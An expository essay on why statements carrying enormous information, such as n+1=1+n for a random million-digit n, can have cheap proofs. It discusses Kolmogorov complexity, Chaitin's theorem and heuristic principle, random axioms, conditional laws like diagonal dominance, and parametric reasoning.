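# Complicated statements with easy proofs: how general laws make their instances cheap to prove

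## What are the information in a statement and the cost of its proof?

How much a mathematical statement contains and how hard it is to prove are different matters, and the two can lie very far apart. Take a whole number n with a million digits, each drawn at random, and the statement

n + 1 = 1 + n

with all the digits of n in place. The American research institute RAND published a suitable n in 1955 as a book of random digits, which RAND (2001) still describes as the largest known source of its kind. The digits began, according to Schneier, in *A Million Random Digits*, as pulses in an electronic roulette wheel with 32 places that produced about one number per second.

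A random decimal digit carries log₂ 10, or about 3.32, bits, so n carries about 3.3 million bits, and no description much shorter than that specifies it. Yet anyone can see that the statement is true, whatever the digits are, because the same number appears on both sides and the order in which one adds two numbers makes no difference. This family of statements is a standard example in logic. Calude and Jürgensen observe in *Is Complexity a Source of Incompleteness?* that the usual axioms of arithmetic prove every one of them trivially, while the complexity of the statements grows without bound as n grows.

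### Formal proofs

A formal theory has a language with a strict grammar, a set of axioms (the formulas it starts from) and a set of inference rules for getting new formulas from old ones. The most familiar rule is modus ponens, which infers B from A and "if A then B". A formal proof is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. It proves the last formula in the sequence. Formal systems differ, but Pudlak (1998), in *The Lengths of Proofs*, requires that for any of them a computer can decide, in time polynomial in the length of the text, whether a given sequence is a proof of a given formula. Checking a proof is therefore routine, even though discovering whether a statement is true may be hard.

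Robinson's Q, a small theory of arithmetic, has seven axioms about zero, addition, multiplication and the successor function s, which takes each number to the next. Two of them, x + 0 = x and x + s(y) = s(x + y), define addition. Peano arithmetic, the standard theory of the whole numbers, adds the principle of induction through an axiom schema. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Schema* (2004) describes a schema as a template with placeholders and a side condition on how to fill them. The induction template is "if 0 has F, and s(x) has F whenever x does, then all numbers have F", where F is a placeholder for a property. The side condition is that the same arithmetical formula must replace every F. Each permitted filling gives an axiom, so a line or two of text specifies infinitely many axioms.

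The encyclopedia distinguishes a schema from a sentence with variables. The schema "(X + Y) = (Y + X)", with the instruction to replace X and Y by numerals, is used to produce sentences and is itself neither true nor false. "For all x and y, x + y = y + x" is a single sentence about numbers. Both play much the same role in making proofs easy, so the term *general law* covers both: a theorem or an axiom schema with a variable or placeholder that stands for any object of some kind. Replacing the variable or placeholder with a particular object gives an *instance* of the law.

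Peano arithmetic proves by induction the general law that x + 1 = 1 + x for every x, and the number n does not appear in the proof. Proving that n + 1 = 1 + n then takes two more lines. The first is "if x + 1 = 1 + x for every x, then n + 1 = 1 + n", an instance of the schema of pure logic that whatever holds of everything holds of any particular thing. The second is n + 1 = 1 + n, which follows by modus ponens.

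### The information of a statement

The standard measure of the information in a text is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, writes the definition as

C(x) = min { |y| : U(y) = x },

where U is a fixed algorithm that turns programs into outputs and |y| is the length of the program y. There is no limit on how long the program may run. Length and information come apart at once under this definition. A one followed by 999,999 zeros is also a million-digit number, and a program of a few dozen characters prints it. RAND's digits allow nothing of the sort. "The number in RAND's book" does identify n for a reader who owns the book, but a program cannot print the digits unless it contains them in some form.

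Nearly all numbers are like RAND's in this respect, as a counting argument shows. There are fewer than 2ᵏ programs shorter than k bits, and each prints at most one text. So among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in 2ᶜ can have a program that saves more than c bits. With c = 7, as Shen notes, that leaves over 99% of strings without such a saving. Among million-digit numbers, fewer than one in 10³⁰ has a program that saves 100 bits out of the 3.3 million. Strings with no program much shorter than themselves are called *incompressible*. The counting argument shows that nearly all strings are incompressible, but it doesn't identify any of them. By a theorem of Gregory Chaitin's, ordinary arithmetic and set theory cannot prove that any particular number this large is incompressible.

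The definition depends only slightly on the programming language. If another language V allows a very short program for x, we can put an interpreter for V, written in the original language, in front of that program. The result is a program in the original language that prints x, and it is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which is the same for every x. For short texts, the interpreter can make up most of the total length. For n, an interpreter of 100,000 bits would change the figure by about 3%.

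The statement n + 1 = 1 + n contains as much information as n, up to a constant, because one short program turns n into the statement and another recovers n from it. The text is longer than n, at 2,000,005 symbols, because n occurs twice, but the second copy adds no information.

None of this depends on addition. Let ρ be a long random formula of propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or" and "not". Then "ρ or not ρ" carries all the information of ρ and is true by its form alone. For any sentence S, however complex, "a contradiction implies S" is also true by its form alone. Salehi (2023), in *On Chaitin's Heuristic Principle and Halting Probability*, uses this example against one attempt to show that a theory's theorems cannot outweigh its axioms.

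### Four measures of cost

The difficulty of proving a statement can refer to at least four quantities. *Proof length* is the number of symbols in a proof, with every formula written in full. *Proof steps* are the number of lines, regardless of their length. *Checking cost* is the computation needed to verify a given proof, and *finding cost* is the computation needed to discover one.

Gottlob Frege, who built the first modern system of formal logic, warned that "the length of a proof ought not to be measured by the yard" (quoted in Buss, 2021, *Gödel and the Lengths of Proofs*), because an author can make a proof look short by skipping steps. A formal proof skips no steps, so counting its symbols is a fair measure of its length, provided that the notation for numbers is compact. In the language of Q, the numeral for n is a zero with n successor signs in front of it, which would need more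 symbols than there are atoms in the observable universe. Buss therefore uses binary numerals, whose length grows with the number of digits in n rather than with n itself. Decimal numerals would work equally well.

A proof's length and its number of steps can differ enormously. Krajíček (1989), in *On the Number of Steps in Proofs*, treats them as separate measures. Krajíček and Pudlák (1988), in *The Number of Proof Lines and the Size of Proofs*, point out that a proof's length is at least its number of lines, but that finding an upper bound on the length from the number of lines is much harder, above all when the language has function symbols such as + and s. The opening example shows why, since a single line of its proof can hold two million digits or more.

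Checking and finding can lie even further apart. On 3 September 2026 Eric Lu announced the factors of RSA-260, a 260-digit challenge number from cryptography. Cook (2026), in *New RSA number factored*, prints the number together with its two prime factors, which have 130 digits each. Consider the statement that RSA-260 is the product of two 130-digit numbers. Its proof consists of the two factors and one multiplication, about 17,000 single-digit products by the school method, and a laptop checks it in an instant. The difficulty of finding the factors, on Cook's estimate, matches that of breaking a cipher with a 74-bit key, which has about 2 × 10²² possible keys. (The record lasted 16 days, until the factoring of the larger RSA-896, which Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, reports.)

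For n + 1 = 1 + n, with the proof from the general law, the four measures come out as follows.

| Measure | Value when n has a million random digits |
| --- | --- |
| Proof length | About four million symbols: n occurs twice in each of the last two lines, and the rest has a fixed size |
| Proof steps | A fixed number, perhaps a few dozen, whether n has one digit or a million |
| Checking cost | Roughly one pass through the text, to see that the copies of n agree; well under a second on a laptop |
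| Finding cost | For anyone who knows the general law, about the work of copying n into the blanks |

The second row shows the benefit of the general law. Q has no induction, but it still proves each instance separately by applying the two axioms for addition. The left side, n + 1, reduces to s(n) in two steps. Reducing the right side, 1 + n, takes one step for each successor in n, so the proof needs about n steps, a number with a million digits.

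The last row leaves out the work of finding the general law, which only has to be done once for all n.

### What "cheap" can mean

The proof's four million symbols would fill several novels, but no proof of this statement could be much shorter. A proof ends with the statement it proves, so it is at least as long as that statement, and when n is incompressible, no change of notation can shorten the statement below about 3.3 million bits. We therefore call a proof cheap if its length is a small multiple of the statement's length (two in the opening example) and checking it takes little more work than reading it, even if the proof is long in absolute terms.

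Krajíček (2021), in *Information in propositional proofs and algorithmic proof search*, gives a more precise way to measure how much a proof adds to its statement. Each program that takes the statement as input and prints a proof gets a score, equal to the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The lowest possible score is the information that a proof must contain beyond the statement. Krajíček defines this for propositional logic, but the idea carries over to arithmetic. For n + 1 = 1 + n, the program copies n into a fixed text, which takes some millions of operations. Its score is therefore its fixed length plus about two dozen bits, compared with the 3.3 million bits in the statement.

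The logarithm of the running time accounts for the work of finding a proof. Without it, RSA-260 would look easy, since a program of fixed length can factor any number given enough time. With it, running a factoring program on RSA-260 adds about 74 bits on Cook's estimate, again leaving aside the fixed length of the program. Each extra bit represents a doubling of the work, so the step from two dozen bits to 74 is larger than it may look. A proof can thus be easy to write down and check but very hard to find, and knowing that a statement has such a proof doesn't tell us whether anyone can find it.

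Proof length also depends on the proof system. In a suitable system "ρ or not ρ" serves as its own proof, as Krajíček remarks, because the whole formula is an instance of an axiom schema. A truth-table proof, which tries every combination of true and false for the variables in ρ, would need 2¹⁰⁰⁰ rows for a formula with a thousand variables. Truth tables are an unusually weak method, and the systems that logicians commonly use are much closer to one another. Pudlak reports that each can simulate the others with at most a polynomial increase in length. This guarantee is looser than the additive constant for Kolmogorov complexity, since a polynomial increase can square the length, turning a million symbols into a trillion. A figure like "twice the length of the statement" is therefore meaningful only for a fixed system, but a gap between polynomial and exponential length remains when one common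 system is replaced by another.

Which statements full of patternless detail have easy proofs, and which don't? If a statement is about one enormous object that nobody can describe briefly, such as a program with billions of arbitrary-looking constants, can it still be easy to prove that the object behaves well?

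## Can a theory prove statements that carry more information than its axioms?

A theory can prove statements that carry more information than its axioms. The axioms of Peano arithmetic fit on a page, and they prove n + 1 = 1 + n, which contains 3.3 million bits of information. But in the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin suggested that a theory cannot yield more information than its axioms contain, and the idea became popular. It grew out of a correct theorem of his that sounds much the same.

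### Chaitin's theorem

To compare a theory with its theorems, we need to measure how much information the theory contains. Peano arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, but a short program can list all its theorems. The program goes through every possible text in order of length, checks whether each one is a proof, and prints the last line if it is. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) defines the complexity of a theory as the length of the shortest program that lists its theorems. The notes use 5,000 bits as an illustrative figure for ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory.

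Chaitin's theorem concerns statements of the form "C(s) > m", where s is a particular string of bits, written out in full, and m is a number. If the theory is sound, meaning that it proves no false statement of this form, then there is a bound L such that it proves "C(s) > m" only for m below L, whatever s is. *Information-Theoretic Limitations of Formal Systems* (Chaitin, 1974) proves this roughly as follows.

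1. Take the shortest program that lists the theory's theorems, and let its length be p bits.
2. Add instructions to go through the list until a theorem "C(s) > m" with m at least L turns up, then to print s and stop. These take a fixed number of bits, c, plus roughly log₂ L bits to write down L.
3. Choose L so large that p + c + log₂ L is less than L. This is always possible, because the logarithm grows so slowly.
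4. Suppose the search succeeds and prints a string s. The theory is sound, so C(s) is greater than L. But a program of fewer than L bits has just printed s, so C(s) is less than L, which is a contradiction.
5. The search therefore never succeeds, and the theory has no theorem of the kind it looks for.

The argument adapts Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest number that nobody can define in under a hundred characters." That phrase is under a hundred characters long, yet it seems to define the number.

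Suppose that ZFC takes 5,000 bits and the search instructions another 1,000. Then L = 7,000 is large enough, since log₂ 7,000 is only about 13. Among strings of 8,000 bits, fewer than one in 2⁹⁹⁹ has a program of 7,000 bits or less, so "C(s) > 7,000" is true of nearly every such string. ZFC can prove this by the same counting argument, but it can't prove "C(s) > 7,000" for any particular string s. Salehi and Seraji (2016) show in *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property* that an algorithm can compute a suitable bound from the theory, but no algorithm can produce, for every consistent theory of this kind, a string whose complexity exceeds the bound.

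The theory can, however, prove every true upper bound "C(s) ≤ m". The proof gives a program of length at most m and traces its steps until it prints s.

The search may run for any length of time, as Coquand (2026) stresses in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*. The paper presents a computer-checked version of the argument as a procedure that turns any proof of "C(s) > L" into a proof that 0 = 1, so this version assumes only that the theory is consistent.

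### The heuristic principle

In the same paper, Chaitin wrote more broadly that in some circumstances one can argue that if some theorems constitute t bits of information and the axioms contain fewer than t, "it is impossible to deduce these theorems from these axioms". In 1982 he compared this to trying to get a twenty-pound theorem out of ten pounds of axioms. The general claim that the theorems of a theory cannot be much more complex than the theory itself became known as Chaitin's heuristic principle.

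The principle is false for Kolmogorov complexity. If we take the illustrative figure of 5,000 bits for ZFC, the statement n + 1 = 1 + n, with RAND's n, carries about 660 times as much information as ZFC. Fewer than 2⁵⁰⁰¹ texts have a complexity of 5,000 bits or less, and ZFC has infinitely many theorems, so all but finitely many of them are more complex than ZFC. Don Fallis published this argument in 1996. Salehi recounts that Chaitin had conceded the point in 1992, and according to Calude and Jürgensen, Chaitin had also discussed n + 1 = 1 + n.

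The principle fails because a simple list can contain complex items. A program of a few dozen characters can print every million-digit number in order, although nearly every number on the list carries about 3.3 million bits of information. That information is supplied by whoever picks one number from the list. The same is true of a theory's list of theorems, where whoever picks an instance of n + 1 = 1 + n supplies the digits of n.

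Raatikainen (1998), in *On Interpreting Chaitin's Incompleteness Theorem*, traces the error to a confusion between using a sentence and mentioning it. Chaitin's theorem limits how much complexity a provable sentence can ascribe to an object. The heuristic principle is about the complexity of the sentence itself. Two sentences about RAND's n bring out the difference:

n ≥ 0

C(n) > 7,000

Both statements contain n once, plus a few fixed symbols, so they carry the same amount of information up to a constant. The first has an easy proof from a general law, while the second has no proof if ZFC is sound and the figures above are right. The amount of information in the statements therefore can't explain why only the first is provable.

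Chaitin later reworded the principle to say that axioms of complexity N cannot prove that a specific object has complexity substantially greater than N. Salehi remarks that this just restates the incompleteness theorem. The original version is still in circulation. *Can quantum gravity be both consistent and complete?* (2025) presents Chaitin's theorem as the claim that no statement above a certain complexity is provable, and infers that a theory of quantum gravity would leave facts about individual microstates unprovable. That inference fails for the same reason as the original principle.

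In a second popular reading, the bound L measures a theory's strength. Michiel van Lambalgen objected in 1989 that infinitely many theories of different strength, all between Peano arithmetic and set theory, have the same lowest possible bound. Raatikainen showed that this lowest bound depends on the first program, in the chosen numbering of programs, that runs forever but that the theory cannot prove runs forever. With a single renumbering, Raatikainen reduces the bound to zero for every sound theory from Robinson's Q up to ZFC.

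The information in a theory's axioms is also a poor measure of its strength. Raatikainen gives the example of a theory whose axioms are an enormous collection of equations n = n for patternless numbers n. The theory contains a great deal of information but is nearly useless, since the single axiom "x = x for every x" proves all of it. The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka, quoted by Calude in *Complexity, Provability and Incompleteness*, denied that Chaitin's measures capture anything one could call information. That seems too harsh, because Kolmogorov complexity does measure how long a description has to be, and only its supposed link with deduction has failed.

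### Subtracting the length

Calude and Jürgensen set out to save the principle with a different measure. Their δ-complexity of a text x is

δ(x) = H(x) − |x|,

where |x| is the length of x and H is a version of Kolmogorov complexity that admits only self-delimiting programs, those that show by themselves where they end. For n + 1 = 1 + n this difference is far below zero, because the text contains n twice and its information only once. Their main result, Theorem 4.6, is that for every sound and consistent theory that includes arithmetic there is a number N such that no theorem has a δ-complexity above N.

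They also show that the measure hardly depends on how formulas are encoded as bits. For any two encodings, a fixed program translates one into the other, so the two values of δ differ by at most a constant. A companion result is that the δ of an encoded formula matches, up to a constant, the δ of the same formula in its original alphabet, converted into bits. Grenet (2018), in *Acceptable Complexity Measures of Theorems*, had to repair the definition for this second result to hold. Calude and Jürgensen had rounded up the number of bits per symbol, which for their alphabet of 15 symbols gives 4 instead of 3.907. Over a million symbols, the discrepancy can reach about 93,000 bits. Grenet rounds only once, at the end.

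The proof of Theorem 4.6 uses no axioms or rules of inference, which suggests that δ-complexity does not explain why some sentences have no proof. A program can always print a formula by containing it, so the complexity of a formula exceeds its length by at most a constant. Grenet fills in the one missing detail, which is how the program marks the end of the formula. It can use a combination such as "++", which no formula contains. (Arbitrary strings of symbols have no such reserved combination, so a typical one needs extra bits, roughly the logarithm of its length, to mark its end, and this is why some strings have a large δ.) Grenet notes that the bound holds for all well-formed formulas. It therefore covers false and unprovable sentences as well as theorems, and with N at this bound, Theorem 4.6 rules out no sentences. Calude and Jürgensen offer "H(x) > m", for large m, as an example of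 an unprovable sentence with high δ-complexity, but this is also a well-formed formula, so the same bound applies to it.

Salehi's objection, which uses the sentence "a contradiction implies S", fits this diagnosis. If S had a very large δ, this sentence would have a large δ too, since it adds only a few symbols to S and loses no information. By Theorem 4.6 it would then be unprovable, although it is true by its form alone. Salehi concludes that δ-complexity does not satisfy the principle. Grenet's bound shows that no such S exists, so the objection does not refute the theorem, but the theorem is vacuous.

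Calude and Jürgensen also conclude that the probability that a true sentence of length n is provable tends to zero as n grows, while the probability that a sentence of length n is true stays above some positive number. This is weaker evidence of widespread incompleteness than it may seem, because the proof counts provable sentences as a share of all strings of n symbols, and the share of strings that are sentences of any kind also tends to zero. Calude and Jürgensen get a positive share for true sentences by substituting every possible string of symbols for x in "H(x) > m", which an ordinary grammar does not allow.

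The conclusion is false if we count only sentences. For every sentence S, the theory proves "0 = 0 or S", which is longer than S by a fixed number of symbols, k. So at least as many sentences of length n are provable as there are sentences of length n − k. If the provable sentences were a vanishing share of the sentences of length n, the number of sentences would have to grow faster than any exponential function of n, which is impossible with a finite alphabet.

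Grenet also asks which other measures could replace δ. An acceptable measure must stay below some bound on the theorems of each theory, exceed any given bound on nearly all long strings, and change by at most a constant when the encoding changes. Making a measure smaller helps it meet the first requirement but makes the second harder to meet.

| Measure | Bounded on theorems? | Large for nearly all long strings? |
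| --- | --- | --- |
| H | No | Yes |
| H divided by length | Yes | No, it is bounded on every string |
| H divided by the logarithm of length | No | Yes |
| H minus length (δ) | Yes | Yes |

The third measure fails because there are too many theorems. If each of k variables is introduced by "for all" or "there is", and the claim that every variable equals itself follows, the result is 2ᵏ theorems of the same length. That is far too many for all of them to have a complexity near the logarithm of their length. Grenet extends the argument to show that no ratio of H to a function of length works. Among linear formulas, only H − ε|x| remains, up to rescaling, with ε between ½ and 1 and lengths converted to bits. But Grenet's second requirement, too, is about strings. If it were about sentences, no measure could meet the first two requirements together, because theorems like "0 = 0 or S" never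 become a negligible share of sentences.

Salehi does construct a weighting under which no theory proves anything heavier than itself and only equivalent theories weigh the same. Salehi numbers all sentences and adds 2⁻ᵏ to a theory's weight for each sentence number k that it proves. A theory that proves more therefore weighs more, so the principle holds by construction. Computing this weight requires knowing what follows from the theory, and Salehi shows that no program can compute a weighting with these two properties for ordinary first-order logic.

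### How much information a proof adds

A search like Chaitin's settles how much information a proof needs. Let S be any theorem of a theory. Consider a program that first produces S, then goes through all texts in order of length until it reaches a proof of S, and prints that proof. Besides the shortest program for S, it needs only the search instructions and the proof checker, which are the same for every S. In the other direction, S is the last line of its proof, so a short program recovers it by discarding everything else. This gives a bound on both sides:

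C(S) − c₁ ≤ C(first proof of S) ≤ C(S) + c₂,

where c₁ and c₂ depend on the theory but not on S. Both ingredients are in Chaitin's 1974 paper, which points out that a proof checker makes it possible to list all theorems mechanically, and that a fixed computation adds at most a constant to complexity.

The bound applies to both deep and trivial theorems. Its left side holds for every proof of S, but its right side holds only for the first proof, because anyone can pad a proof with irrelevant lines of random digits.

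Chaitin explains that no computable function of a theorem's length limits the length of its shortest proof in a theory like Peano arithmetic. If one did, a program could decide whether any statement is a theorem by checking all texts up to the limit, and no program can decide that. So some short theorems have only immensely long proofs. If a statement of 1,000 bits has a first proof of 10²⁰ symbols, that proof still contains at most 1,000 bits of information plus a constant, so it is almost as compressible as a row of zeros.

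Easy theorems therefore differ from hard ones in how long their proofs are and how long those proofs take to find. Kolmogorov complexity reflects neither, but a measure that takes running time into account, such as Krajíček's, can.

### Adding random axioms

Chaitin's theorem suggests an easy way to get new axioms. If we toss a coin n times, record the result as a string x, and add the axiom "C(x) ≥ n − 1,000", the chance that the axiom is false is below 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. If n is large enough, the old theory cannot prove it. The computer scientist Richard Lipton asked in 2011 whether such axioms would be useful. Shen (2011) answered in *Are Random Axioms Useful?* that they make the theory stronger but don't help to prove anything interesting.

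Suppose we choose a statement F before tossing the coin, and call a string helpful if adding its axiom would yield a proof of F. Suppose also that more than a fraction 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ of all strings of length n are helpful. The old theory proves, by counting, that the axiom is false for at most that fraction of strings, so it proves that the axiom is true for at least one helpful string. F follows whichever string that is, so the old theory could already prove F. Therefore, if the old theory can't prove F, the chance of hitting a helpful string is at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Random axioms do bring new theorems, but these are about whichever strings happened to come up.

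Random axioms may still make proofs shorter. Shen's argument goes through the helpful strings case by case, and there can be exponentially many. *The axiomatic power of Kolmogorov complexity* (Bienvenu, Romashchenko and colleagues, 2013) considers a wider class of random axioms, such as "if these two polynomials agree at the point r, they agree everywhere", with r drawn at random from a large finite field. This axiom is true for nearly every r, and it replaces a comparison at every point with a single one. If every proof using such axioms could be replaced by an ordinary proof that is at most polynomially longer, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal. Every problem solvable with a moderate amount of memory would then have short, easily checked certificates for its "yes" answers, which most complexity theorists think unlikely.

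Well-chosen axioms of the same form are far more powerful. Let r be the first string of n bits, in alphabetical order, that has no program shorter than n bits, and add the axiom "C(r) ≥ n". Run all programs shorter than n bits side by side until every n-bit string before r has appeared as an output. Any program that halts later than this gives a description of r: run all the short programs for as long as that program took to halt, and take the first n-bit string that has not appeared. If the program were shorter than n bits by more than a certain constant, this description would be shorter than n bits too, which would contradict the axiom. The theory can therefore prove that every program that short which is still running at this point will run forever. This settles many questions in mathematics, because a claim that all numbers have some checkable property is equivalent to a claim that a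 search for a counterexample never ends.

A randomly chosen string of the same length carries about as much information as r, but the axiom about its complexity is far less powerful. Bienvenu and colleagues show that, for any one unprovable statement, the axiom "C(x) ≥ n − 10" can be added for more than 99.9% of the strings of every length n without making that statement provable. Even the axioms about r no longer prove every true statement of the "all numbers" kind if they state only that C(r) ≥ n − c log n, for a suitable constant c.

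The axiom about r is powerful, but proofs from it are very long, because the wait for the last string before r grows faster than any computable function of n. Chaitin had found the same problem in 1974 with another short axiom, which gives the exact number of programs of up to n bits that halt. That axiom takes only about n bits to write down, and it determines every string of complexity up to n, together with its complexity. But Chaitin found that the proofs are enormously long unless one adopts as axioms practically all the theorems one wants to prove.

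## How does one general proof cover endlessly many complicated cases?

Once we have proved that x + 1 = 1 + x for every x, we can settle endlessly many questions, each with only two more lines of proof. The same four steps work in all the standard proof systems: we prove the law for a variable, generalise, substitute a term for the variable, and detach the result. Chaitin's halting axiom also settles endlessly many questions, but only through enormously long proofs.

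### From one variable to every number

The proof assumes only that the variable x is a number. In Peano arithmetic, 1 is short for s(0), so the axioms for addition give x + 1 = s(x + 0) = s(x). Proving that 1 + x also equals s(x) requires induction. For x = 0, we have 1 + 0 = 1 = s(0). If 1 + x = s(x), then 1 + s(x) = s(1 + x) = s(s(x)), so the equation also holds for s(x). Since x + 1 and 1 + x both equal s(x), x + 1 = 1 + x.

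Next we generalise. In the Hilbert-style system that Pudlak describes, we may go from "if A, then φ(x)" to "if A, then φ(y) for every y", provided that x does not occur in A. This condition ensures that x is arbitrary. Without it, the trivial statement "if x = 0, then x = 0" would yield "if x = 0, then every number is 0", and substituting 0 for x would prove that every number is 0. Our law assumes nothing about x, so A can be a simple truth such as 0 = 0.

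We substitute using the schema "if P(x) for every x, then P(t)", where t is any term, meaning any expression that names a number. This schema also requires that no variable in t become bound by a quantifier in P. For example, we may not infer "there is a y different from y" from "for every x there is a y different from x". The numeral n meets this condition because it contains no variables. Modus ponens then lets us infer P(t) from the law and the schema.

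Buss, in *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh*, remarks that getting from a law to an instance takes a constant number of steps, whatever the law and whatever the number. The number of symbols does depend on both. If x occurs k times in the law and t has |t| symbols, then t appears k times in the line from the schema and k times in the last line. The whole proof has

L + 2k|t|

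symbols, where L does not depend on t. In the opening example k is 2 and |t| is a million, which gives the four million symbols. For a fixed law the growth is linear in the length of the term. If the law is long as well, k can be large, and the logician Rohit Parikh noted in 1971 that the length of an instance can be proportional to the length of the law times the length of the term.

The notation for n makes no difference to the number of steps, only to |t|, which would be unmanageable with successor signs alone. Doubling gives a compact numeral without any new axioms. The number 13, for example, is 1101 in binary, and we can write it as

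2·(2·(2·1 + 1)) + 1,

where 2 is short for s(s(0)). Each binary digit adds at most about 15 symbols, so RAND's number becomes a term of roughly 40 million symbols, which fits easily on a laptop.

The proof never calculates the value of the term. If the language has a symbol for powers, we can substitute 67 to the power 257⁷²⁹. Buss mentions this as the kind of number whose concrete existence some logicians and philosophers have doubted. Written in decimal, it would have about 10¹⁷⁵⁷ digits. The proof that adding 1 on the left or on the right gives the same result still takes two short lines after the law.

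### From one formula to every formula

Propositional logic has no variables that range over formulas and no "for every". To prove "ρ or not ρ" for a long random formula ρ, we instead write a proof with a placeholder A and fill it in everywhere. A standard textbook example proves "if A, then A" from two axiom schemas:

P → (Q → P)

(P → (Q → R)) → ((P → Q) → (P → R))

The arrow means "if ... then". The following table shows the five-line proof, copied from *Theorem idALT* (1992), an entry in Metamath Proof Explorer, a public database of computer-checked proofs.

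| Line | Formula | Reason | Copies of A |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A → (A → A) | Upper schema | 3 |
| 2 | A → ((A → A) → A) | Upper schema | 4 |
| 3 | (A → ((A → A) → A)) → ((A → (A → A)) → (A → A)) | Lower schema | 9 |
| 4 | (A → (A → A)) → (A → A) | Modus ponens, lines 2 and 3 | 5 |
| 5 | A → A | Modus ponens, lines 1 and 4 | 2 |

Many textbooks treat "A or B" as shorthand for "if not A, then B". "ρ or not ρ" is then shorthand for "if not ρ, then not ρ", which is line 5 with "not ρ" in place of A. The proof contains 23 copies of ρ, so if ρ has a million symbols, the proof has a little over 23 million, still in five lines. According to the Metamath entry, any other formula can replace five of these copies. Using a single letter in those places leaves 18 copies of ρ.

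This requires more copying than the arithmetical example, where n appeared only in the last two lines. Here ρ appears in every line, so a proof skeleton of 500 lines would contain hundreds or thousands of copies. We can avoid this by citing an already proved schema. Metamath Proof Explorer's *Theorem exmid* (1992) does this in two lines. The first is "if not A, then not A", which follows by citation, and the second is "A or not A". Together they contain four copies of A.

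### Laws with a condition

Every number n satisfies n + 1 = 1 + n. Most useful laws are narrower and have the form "every object that meets condition D has property P", which we call a *conditional law*. Substituting an object a gives "if a meets D, then a has P". Before we can detach the conclusion, we have to prove that a meets D. The cost therefore has three parts:

cost of proving P(a) = cost of the law, paid once + cost of substituting a + cost of checking D(a)

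If we apply a general law to a million objects, each object accounts for a millionth of the work of proving the law. Substituting an object a into the law takes work proportional to the size of a. The work of checking that a meets the law's condition varies most, and it determines whether the law is useful. "Every invertible matrix is invertible" is a conditional law with a trivial proof, but it saves no work, because checking its condition is the whole original problem.

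A better law about matrices shows how much work a condition can save. A matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns represents 1,000 linear equations in 1,000 unknowns, and it is *invertible* if the equations have exactly one solution whatever numbers are on their right-hand sides. Suppose we choose each of the 999,000 off-diagonal entries at random from the whole numbers between −99 and 99, and set every diagonal entry to 100,000. The matrix then contains about 7.6 million bits of information, more than twice as much as RAND's number. Is it invertible?

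A matrix is *strictly diagonally dominant* if in every row i the diagonal entry outweighs all the others together:

|aᵢᵢ| > Σⱼ≠ᵢ |aᵢⱼ|

Every such matrix is invertible. According to Higham (2021), in *What is a diagonally dominant matrix*, Lévy first stated this in 1881 with additional assumptions, and mathematicians rediscovered it so often that Olga Taussky wrote a paper in 1949 pointing out the repetition. The proof, as PlanetMath's *Levy-Desplanques theorem* presents it, takes a few lines:

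1. Suppose that the matrix is not invertible. Then there are numbers x₁, x₂, ..., not all zero, that solve the equations with zeros on the right-hand side.
2. Let x_k be the one with the largest absolute value. Equation k gives a_kk·x_k = −Σⱼ≠ₖ aₖⱼ·xⱼ.
3. Take absolute values. No |xⱼ| is larger than |x_k|, so |a_kk|·|x_k| is at most |x_k| times the sum of the other |aₖⱼ|.
4. Divide by |x_k|, which is not zero. Then |a_kk| is at most the sum of the other |aₖⱼ|, which contradicts strict dominance in row k.

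The proof uses neither the size of the matrix nor the value of any particular entry. Mathlib, the mathematical library of the proof checker Lean, contains a formal version for square matrices of every finite size. It states that if the inequality holds for each row, the determinant is nonzero, which means the matrix is invertible. The formal proof takes six lines and uses a more general theorem, whose own proof takes about thirty.

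To apply the law, we add up 999 absolute values in each row and compare the sum with the diagonal entry, which takes about a million operations for the whole matrix. Gaussian elimination, the standard method for a matrix with no special structure, takes about ⅔ × 1,000³, or 670 million. Exact elimination is slower because the numbers grow along the way, and the determinant of this matrix has about 5,000 digits. Calculating with remainders modulo a prime keeps the numbers small but doesn't reduce the number of operations.

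A single check can also let us apply several laws. In our matrix, the other entries in a row add up to at most 999 × 99 = 98,901, so the diagonal entry exceeds their sum by a margin of at least 1,099. An eigenvalue is a number λ such that the matrix multiplies some nonzero vector by λ. Gershgorin's theorem, the general theorem in Mathlib, places every eigenvalue in a disc centred on a diagonal entry, with radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. Here every eigenvalue lies within 98,901 of 100,000. *What Is Gershgorin's Theorem?* (2022) derives the invertibility law from the fact that no disc of a strictly dominant matrix contains zero. Another theorem, which Higham credits to Varah, uses the margin to bound the inverse. For our matrix, it implies that changing every right-hand side by at most 1 changes each unknown by at most 1/1,099.

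Some conditions are easy to check only if the proof includes extra information. Higham describes matrices that are not dominant but become so when we multiply each column by a suitable positive number, and these matrices are invertible too. Someone who has found 1,000 suitable multipliers can include them in the proof. The checker then has to do about a million extra multiplications but doesn't need to know how anyone found the multipliers, as with the factors in the statement about RSA-260.

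### Treating an object as an unknown

The proof about dominant matrices treats the matrix as an unknown and uses only the dominance condition. This is *parametric reasoning*. Longo (1998), in *Prototype Proofs in Type Theory*, traces the idea to the logician Jacques Herbrand, who described the proof of a theorem about all x as "a prototype of each individual proof". Mathematicians cannot check the real numbers one by one, so to prove something about all of them, they write "let x be an arbitrary real number" and give one proof that uses only the fact that x is a real number. The same proof then works for any particular real number.

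The theory of programming languages gives a precise way to tell whether a proof or a program really makes no use of the details. A *polymorphic* function works on data of many types, such as a function that reverses lists of numbers, letters or anything else. In the 1960s, Christopher Strachey distinguished functions that do the same thing for every type from different functions that only share a name. The plus sign in many languages is of the second kind, because it runs different code for whole numbers and decimal fractions.

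John Reynolds believed that the meaning of a correctly typed program should not depend on how the machine represents its basic types. He proved a theorem to this effect in 1974 and a more general one, the abstraction theorem, in 1983. Wadler summarizes the abstraction theorem in *The Girard-Reynolds Isomorphism* as saying that every program in a certain pure language takes related arguments to related results. This property is now known as *parametricity*.

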